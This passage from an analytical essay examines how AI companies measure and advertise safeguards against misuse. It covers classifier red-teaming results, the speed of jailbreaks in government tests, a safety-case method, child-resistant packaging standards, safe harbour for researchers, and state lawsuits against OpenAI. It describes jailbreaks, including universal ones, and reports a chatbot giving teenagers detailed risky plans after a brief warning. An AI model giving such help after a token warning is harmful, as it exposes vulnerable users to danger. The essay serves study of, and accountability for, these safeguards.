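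This pause is separate from the delay that made headlines, which pushed back the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks so the company could work on security and alignment. Both decisions prevent some misuse while they last but produce no evidence about users. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to prove that people who misused its models did so on purpose, it could have released the models with the imperfect classifiers and a clear warning.

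The company is also spending more on safety work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This may be a sign that caution can improve a company's reputation with investors, but one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

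None of this guarantees that Anthropic will hold back the next model. According to PC Gamer, it had earlier dropped a commitment to pause development if suitable safeguards weren't ready. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe AI lab. The company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. Amodei wants legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, which would make such decisions depend less on one company's judgement.

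### Signs that a safeguard is mainly evidentiary

Outsiders can judge a safeguard by what the company does once it is in use. Three omissions suggest that a safeguard mainly produces evidence:

- **The company doesn't measure harm after circumvention.** It counts refusals, warnings and bans, but not how much useful help people got when they succeeded. For instance, it could review a sample of conversations in which users had got past a refusal, and grade how dangerous the answers were. OpenAI did something similar when it compared the severity of unsafe answers from o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.
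- **The company doesn't repair gaps it knows about.** Tesla's recall came more than seven years after the 2016 crash that led to the safety board's recommendations, and even then Tesla didn't restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. Anthropic's new classifier is an example of the opposite.
- **The company doesn't limit repeated attempts.** McGee's strikeouts came at an average rate of about one every four days. If Tesla had locked drivers out of Autopilot for a long period after the fifth, McGee would have reached that limit in about three weeks.

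Each sign has innocent explanations. A company may measure harm but keep the results secret so that they don't help attackers. An unrepaired gap is much stronger evidence if a fix was available and affordable. In McGee's case, an expert for the victims wrote that Tesla had the technology to keep Autopilot off roads like the one where he crashed. How long the company has known about the gap also matters, since a week's delay may just mean engineers are testing a repair.

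Limits on attempts can hurt honest users if every refusal counts. A biology student who gets several mistaken refusals in an evening shouldn't lose her account. A better limit would count only requests for seriously dangerous help and send the user to a human reviewer before a ban, though even that would not suit a person in crisis.

The signs are more informative together, because a company that measures harm but can't yet close a gap may just face a hard problem. If a company knows about the gap, can afford to fix it, lets the same people keep trying and never checks what they obtain, it gets little from the safeguard except a record of who got past it.

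Outsiders need access to check most of this. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, Johnson reports, and people suing a company can sometimes obtain its internal records, as the Benavides family did with the records of McGee's strikeouts. The private bodies in Ball's proposal could ask for the same information before certifying a developer. They could require the developer to report the harm that follows circumvention, the age of every known gap, and the number of serious attempts an account can make before someone intervenes.

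## How the aim affects claims of robustness

A safeguard's *robustness* is how well it holds up against people trying to get past it. A company that calls its chatbot robust could be basing that on any of several measurements, and a chatbot can do well on one and badly on another.

The easiest measurement is the *attack success rate*. Testers collect known attacks, run them against the system, and report the share that work. They can repeat this after every update, but real attackers don't stick to a fixed list. Companies therefore also have a *red team*, a group of skilled people, attack the system however they like, and record how long the team takes to succeed. Neither figure measures how much harm an attacker could then do. Testers estimate this by comparing the answers the attacker obtained with those the same model gives without safeguards.

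These are invented results for two chatbots:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks that succeed (of 1,000) | 10 | 100 |
| Time an expert needs to find a new attack | 2 hours | 40 hours |
| Useful detail in the answers afterwards, compared with no safeguards | 90% | 20% |

An expert might need only an afternoon to get nearly all the dangerous help System X can give, but a full working week to get a fifth of what System Y can give. Yet X's maker could truthfully advertise that X blocks 99% of known attacks, while Y's maker could claim only 90%. This might happen if X's engineers had trained its filter on the same list of attacks they later used to test it.

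### Failures that drop out of the count

A company can also improve its figures by changing what it counts as a failure. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 dangerous answers in a month, 950 to users who reworded a refused request and 50 to users who simply asked. If the company classes the 950 as "misuse" rather than as safeguard failures, it can report only 50 failures.

The company then adds a refusal that anyone can get past by asking again. Of the 50 users who used to get an answer immediately, 10 now give up, 35 ask again and succeed, and 5 never see the refusal. Reported failures fall by 90%, from 50 to 5, but the chatbot still gives 990 dangerous answers, only 1% fewer than before. The refusal has mostly moved failures into a category that the company doesn't report.

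A count of a safeguard's failures that excludes misusers leaves out the people the safeguard was built to stop. Engineers still have a good reason to record whether a user circumvented the safeguard, because a skilled attack and a plain question may need different fixes. The company can publish the number of failures with circumvention, the number without, and the total.

### Anthropic's classifiers

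Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests of how well a safeguard prevents misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with two filters, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer as it appears. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", here a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block.

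The company then offered rewards to anyone who could find a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Participants found one, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The filters also increased the computation required by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested several successors. Red-teamers looked for a strategy that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the unguarded model's answer did. An attack was "high-risk" if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions. This is a good definition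 because it depends on what the attacker obtained, not just on whether the model refused.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per million attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% |
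| Probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

The last system is the one Anthropic considers ready for everyday use. Its probe, a detector that uses very little compute, monitors the model's internal activity while the model writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and the system combines their two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The red team spent about 1,736 hours attacking the system and took 30 hours to find the only high-risk attack. Nobody found an attack that got harmful answers to all eight questions.

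The fall in cost and refusals is clearer than the gain in robustness. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks. If attempts were independent, that rate would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together have a stronger record, with 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts.

A reward programme also can't attract every capable attacker. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside it found one, using automated tools and substantial effort. Disclosing this failure makes the rest of their results easier to trust.

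A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past a filter may therefore receive worse help than an ordinary user. The drop in capability depends on the attack, so a developer can't count on it as a second line of defence.

### How long government testers need

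The UK government's AI Security Institute attacks models from many companies, so their robustness can be compared. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in how long attacks took for certain kinds of malicious request. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. Every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way.

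The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the subject of the request. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow category of biological requests, but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) attributes improvements in safeguards to companies' effort and investment, not to more intelligent models. Capability scores explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. A company that advertised its chatbot as robust because of the five-hour result would mislead anyone worried about the other categories.

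More recent results are mixed. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reports that the red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That February, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of human effort are a less reliable measure of robustness when a computer can do much of the searching.

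Money may be a better measure of robustness. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, though that does not mean nobody could break them. The results show that much stronger safeguards were available in July 2026 than some companies were using.

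### From hours to harm

Six hours of expert work could be a serious obstacle or a trivial one, depending on who wants to get past and how badly. A *safety case* tries to settle this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer:

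1. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know.
2. A red team tries to get the requests answered. The developer plots how many each member has fulfilled against the hours spent, and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model).
3. The developer estimates how much time an attacker would need without the chatbot, with an unguarded chatbot, and with the safeguarded one.
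4. It combines these times with an estimate of how long people are willing to spend, which gives the extra harm the chatbot would cause.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how the last two steps work. Suppose 10,000 people want to carry out some attack. Without AI, preparing it takes 1,000 hours, and 1% of them would put in that much time. An unguarded chatbot cuts the work to 200 hours, which 10% would accept. Safeguards add 500 hours of jailbreaking, for a total of 700, which 2% would accept. There would be 100 serious attempts without the chatbot, 1,000 with the unguarded one and 200 with the safeguarded one. The safeguards prevent 800 attempts, but releasing the chatbot with them still adds 100.

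If someone then publishes a working jailbreak, the 500 hours may shrink to a few minutes for everyone else, and most of the 800 prevented attempts would no longer be prevented. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, search social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, and repair the safeguards or restrict access before the risk reaches the limit. Their example allows a month for this.

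The method also measures how much an account ban helps prevent misuse. The developer doesn't ban red-team members during the main test, because that would waste their time. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, based on how long a separate team needs to get a new account past the identity checks. A ban adds only ten minutes if a banned user can open another account in that time.

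The estimate of how long would-be attackers are willing to spend is the weakest part, because nobody can survey them and it relies on experts' judgement instead. The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it provides little reassurance about a government's weapons programme. But nobody can hide failures by calling them misuse, because the example counts only misusers' attempts, and proof that they acted deliberately would not change the result.

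### What a pill bottle has to prove

American regulators have tested a much simpler safeguard, child-resistant packaging, in this way for decades. Under federal rules (16 CFR part 1700), a package passes if enough children between 42 and 51 months old fail to open it. The children get five minutes to try, then an adult silently shows them how to open the package, and they get another five minutes. The tester also tells children who haven't tried their teeth that they may use them. At least 85% must fail before the demonstration, and at least 80% must still have failed by the end.

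This test counts every child who opens the bottle against the package and excludes none for misuse, since misuse is what the cap is meant to prevent. The demonstration resembles publishing a jailbreak, because testing after it measures how well the safeguard holds once people know the method. An AI company could report its results before and after giving testers the best attack known at the time.

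The rules also take severity into account. Blister packs and similar packaging fail with a given child only if the child reaches an amount that could cause serious injury or illness, or more than eight units if that is fewer. Another part of the test guards against the equivalent of over-refusal by requiring that at least 90% of the adults aged 50 to 70 who try the package can open it and, if it is meant to be resealed, close it again properly.

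The percentages themselves wouldn't suit every AI safeguard. A cap that one child in five can open still prevents many poisonings, partly because most children never get ten uninterrupted minutes with a bottle. People who want to misuse an AI system can keep trying for weeks and share what they learn, and for the most dangerous requests even one success could be unacceptable.

### Who is allowed to check

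AI companies can close the account of anyone who gets past their safeguards, including a researcher who is only testing them. In the pill-bottle test, by contrast, a company can't improve its result by banning children who open the bottle. The researcher's log also looks much like a misuser's, because both contain refused requests, attempts to get around the refusals, and perhaps a dangerous answer.

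Shifting responsibility to users affects what outsiders can find out. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a joint submission with academic researchers to the US Copyright Office, quotes a team that ran only a small jailbreaking experiment because it risked suspension. It also describes a researcher who reported that a model readily produced copyrighted images. The model's owner banned the researcher's account and its replacements, then changed its terms to threaten users whose infringement cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

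Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise two protections to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing their findings: a *legal safe harbour* from lawsuits by the company and a *technical safe harbour* from account suspension. To keep companies from favouring friendly researchers, independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, or companies could offer a transparent appeal. More than 350 researchers and professionals signed an open letter in support.

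Companies have good reasons for some limits on protecting researchers. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so a promise to protect everyone who does would also protect misusers. Testing can produce a real weapon recipe, and publishing a jailbreak can help attackers until the company fixes the gap. Checking researchers' identities beforehand would solve much of the first problem. To address the others, the Hacking Policy Council proposed protecting tests only if they are run in an environment designed to avoid harm and their results are used mainly to make AI more trustworthy.

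The council wanted this protection written into an exemption from section 1201, the digital-lock law, and the Justice Department's computer-crime section supported an exemption for good-faith research. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to grant one, partly for lack of evidence that the law deterred such research. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which lobbied for the exemption, takes some comfort from the finding that common testing methods don't violate section 1201. The finding doesn't protect researchers from hacking law, breach-of-contract claims or account bans.

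Since then, access for invited testers has grown. HackerOne supported the red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers, and the AI Security Institute works with companies and shares the problems it finds. But OpenAI's 2026 terms still forbid users from bypassing its protective measures. Invited testers usually get better access than outsiders would and can report a dangerous gap privately, but they depend on the company's goodwill. A customer comparing chatbots also needs results from people the company can't exclude, and needs to know which product failed. *The New York Times* watched Davies's team get a dangerous recipe from one AI system but agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the system.

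### Safety as a promise to consumers

Most consumers see advertisements but never see a red-team report. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of breaking the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. It quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and objects to marketing that assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.

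Florida alleges in its complaint that the free version of ChatGPT didn't check users' ages, and that parents could use the parental controls only if their child's account was linked to theirs, which OpenAI didn't require. The complaint also cites researchers who posed as teenagers and typically received a brief warning about risky behaviour, followed by detailed, personalised plans for it. If that is accurate, the warning left a record that ChatGPT had mentioned the danger, but ChatGPT withheld nothing. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state is seeking court orders, including one to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

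One piece of Florida's evidence could help either side. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes when it received unsafe input. Florida cites this to show that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI could answer that it had disclosed the danger publicly, though few parents who saw a reassuring advertisement would have read the report.

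Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety about harmful products. The complaints also allege that some guardrails are easy to circumvent, that OpenAI tested new models too little, and that it never fulfilled a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits are not independent of one another.

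Kentucky alleged that Character.AI's filters are easy to circumvent, which is similar to the allegation against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls Kentucky's case the first state action against an AI chatbot.

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, but that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). "Industry-leading" only compares OpenAI's protections with its competitors', so it could be true of a weak safeguard if everyone else's were weaker. In August, OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the states' allegations may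 concern events before that release. But the week before the suits, the watchdog group Common Sense Media had reported that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

Improvements made in August can't make an earlier advertisement true, though they could affect whether a court needs to order changes now. No court has yet decided whether any of OpenAI's statements were deceptive.

Evidence of a user's intent helps a company much less in a case about misleading advertising than in an injury suit. If a state alleges that an advertisement misled parents, the main issue is what the company led them to believe and whether it was true. Proof that a 15-year-old deliberately got around a filter doesn't show that the company described the filter accurately to the parents. Records showing that thousands of teenagers deliberately and easily got around the filter would support the state's case.

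### Advertising a safeguard and blaming whoever passes it

A company can sometimes advertise strong safeguards and later blame a user for getting past them without contradicting itself. If a bicycle-lock maker advertises that a lock resists bolt cutters for five minutes, and a thief cuts through it in ten, the advertisement was accurate and the thief is still to blame. If the maker called the lock unbreakable, or the thief opened it with a hairpin, the thief is just as guilty, but the buyer also has a good complaint against the maker.

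An AI company can consistently claim both that its safeguard is robust and that a user who gets past it is responsible, provided the claim of robustness is specific enough to check and the user's effort matches it. Suppose a company states that skilled testers needed 30 hours to get past its biology filter, and a user gets past it after 40 hours. The result fits the company's claim, and hardly anyone would spend 40 hours on this by accident. To remain consistent, the company must also count that user as a failure of the filter in its next report.

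A company contradicts itself if it tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers and then blames a teenager who got past a safeguard with little effort, as Adam Raine's parents allege he did with one short sentence. A promise of safety for teenagers covers those who test limits. The company could still argue that the teenager was partly at fault or that something else caused the harm, but it could not argue that the safeguard worked as advertised.

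Good robustness testing also makes it harder for a company to argue, in a misuse defence, that the next circumvention was unforeseeable, which could give its lawyers a reason to prefer fewer tests or vaguer reports. But the same tests are the company's best evidence that it took the danger seriously, particularly if it fixed the flaws that testers found. Avoiding tests would leave the company worse off if outside researchers or government testers had already shown that its safeguard was easy to bypass.
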